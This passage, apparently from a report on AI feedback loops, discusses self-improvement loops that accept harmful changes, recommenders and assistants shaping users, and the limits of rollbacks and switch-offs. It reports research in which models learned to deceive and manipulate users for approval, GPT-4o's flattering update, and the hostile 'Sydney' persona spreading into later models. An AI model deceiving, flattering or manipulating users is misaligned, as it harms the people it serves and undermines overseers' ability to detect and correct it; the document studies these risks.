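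A loop that no longer needs people could run even faster. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves, test them and keep the one with the best score if it appears to be an improvement. Suppose every proposed change lowers performance by 0.2 points, but chance makes the best one look like an improvement in half of the rounds. Performance then falls by an average of 0.1 points a round, or 10 points in 100 rounds, even though every change the system accepts looked like an improvement in testing. Such mistakes become more common as the system compares more proposals at once, and rarer as it uses more test questions.

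The calculation assumes that all the proposals are harmful and that the system uses new test questions each time. Reusing questions is common and could make the system more cautious, but it might also keep a version that won partly by luck. The result weakens one of the main reasons for reassurance, because a company with plenty of measurements can still miss a decline if it uses the same noisy scores to choose changes and to judge them.

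### Ability to plan

Most of the evidence about recommenders comes from systems that predict immediate reactions, or from systems whose planning isn't visible to outsiders. We can therefore learn little from it about a system that can pursue approval over months.

Williams and colleagues found that harm doesn't require much planning. Their models learned to deceive and manipulate in conversations where they had only one or two turns. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They expect better training methods to make long-term manipulation more effective, but they didn't show this in their experiments.

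Planning could also weaken natural limits on feedback loops, such as boredom. A system that planned ahead could learn to change the subject just before Ana got bored with baking videos and return to them later, keeping her watching without reducing its influence.

The earlier example of baking and political videos gives the threshold view some support, because the planning recommender switched strategy at a threshold, though that threshold differed between users.

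### Breadth of influence

A recommender influences which videos Ana watches. An assistant might help her write an email, interpret a medical test and settle an argument, so any bias it has can affect parts of her life that her video feed did not.

Feedback loops outside entertainment can also affect people who don't use the system. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Ensign and colleagues of software that sends police to the districts with the most recorded crime. Officers discover more crime where they patrol, so the software keeps sending them back to the same districts, and the resulting crime pattern no longer matches the historical data. Residents can't stop the loop by getting bored or switching to another app, but correcting for the effect of patrols on the records offered a way to fix the problem.

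Qiu and colleagues point out that recommenders adjust to each user, whereas most language models learn from all users collectively. A recommender might therefore divide people into separate groups, while an assistant could make a whole population more alike. They think personalising the assistant wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because it could replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

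An assistant's breadth also has advantages. Someone who asks an assistant about many subjects gives it a more varied record than someone who only watches baking videos gives a video recommender. Users can also ask an assistant directly for the opposing view. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of the increases in variety they found may have come from people learning to use the models' versatility.

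Kulveit and colleagues worry that the checks on these feedback loops could fail together. When a feed becomes harmful, customers can leave, newspapers can investigate and governments can fine the company. If similar AI systems advised the customers, wrote the news and drafted the rules, those corrections would no longer be independent of the problem. They also imagine human creators making work mainly for AI audiences, as some already cater to the quirks of recommendation algorithms. People's boredom would then matter less, because a growing share of the audience would be AI.

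### Switching off and rolling back

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because it still had the old one, ran the model on servers it controlled, noticed the problem and was willing to act. The rollback is good evidence that a company can reverse an update quickly under those conditions. It was also an easy case, because the flattery appeared all at once and anyone could see it. If the flattery had increased a little with each update for two years, no single version would have stood out as the one to withdraw.

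Being able to roll back an update also matters little if a company has no reason to do it. OpenAI's trial had shown that users liked the new version. If the harm had affected only 2% of users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, ratings and usage could have stayed high while those users got worse answers.

Control can also weaken for technical reasons. A company that publishes a model for others to download can't recall every copy. Even a model that stays on the company's servers can leave traces in the data used to train later ones. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data. A few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in other companies' models, including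 Meta's Llama 3.1. The harm was small, and developers now usually train their models to avoid this behaviour, but switching off the original chatbot would not have removed Sydney from the other models.

People's behaviour can also preserve a system's effects after the system changes. On X, users kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. Someone who relies on an assistant for medical or financial decisions might find it even harder to go back to making them alone, especially if they are out of practice. Kulveit and colleagues extend this to whole economies, where firms that expect automation stop training people for the work and then have no trained workers to go back to.

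That outcome isn't inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while humans gradually lose influence. Companies have interrupted their own systems before, as YouTube did when it demoted borderline videos. Operators of a more capable system might no longer be able to do so after several years of growing dependence, but they can check this in advance by keeping older versions, practising rollbacks and measuring whether users' behaviour recovers along with the model's.
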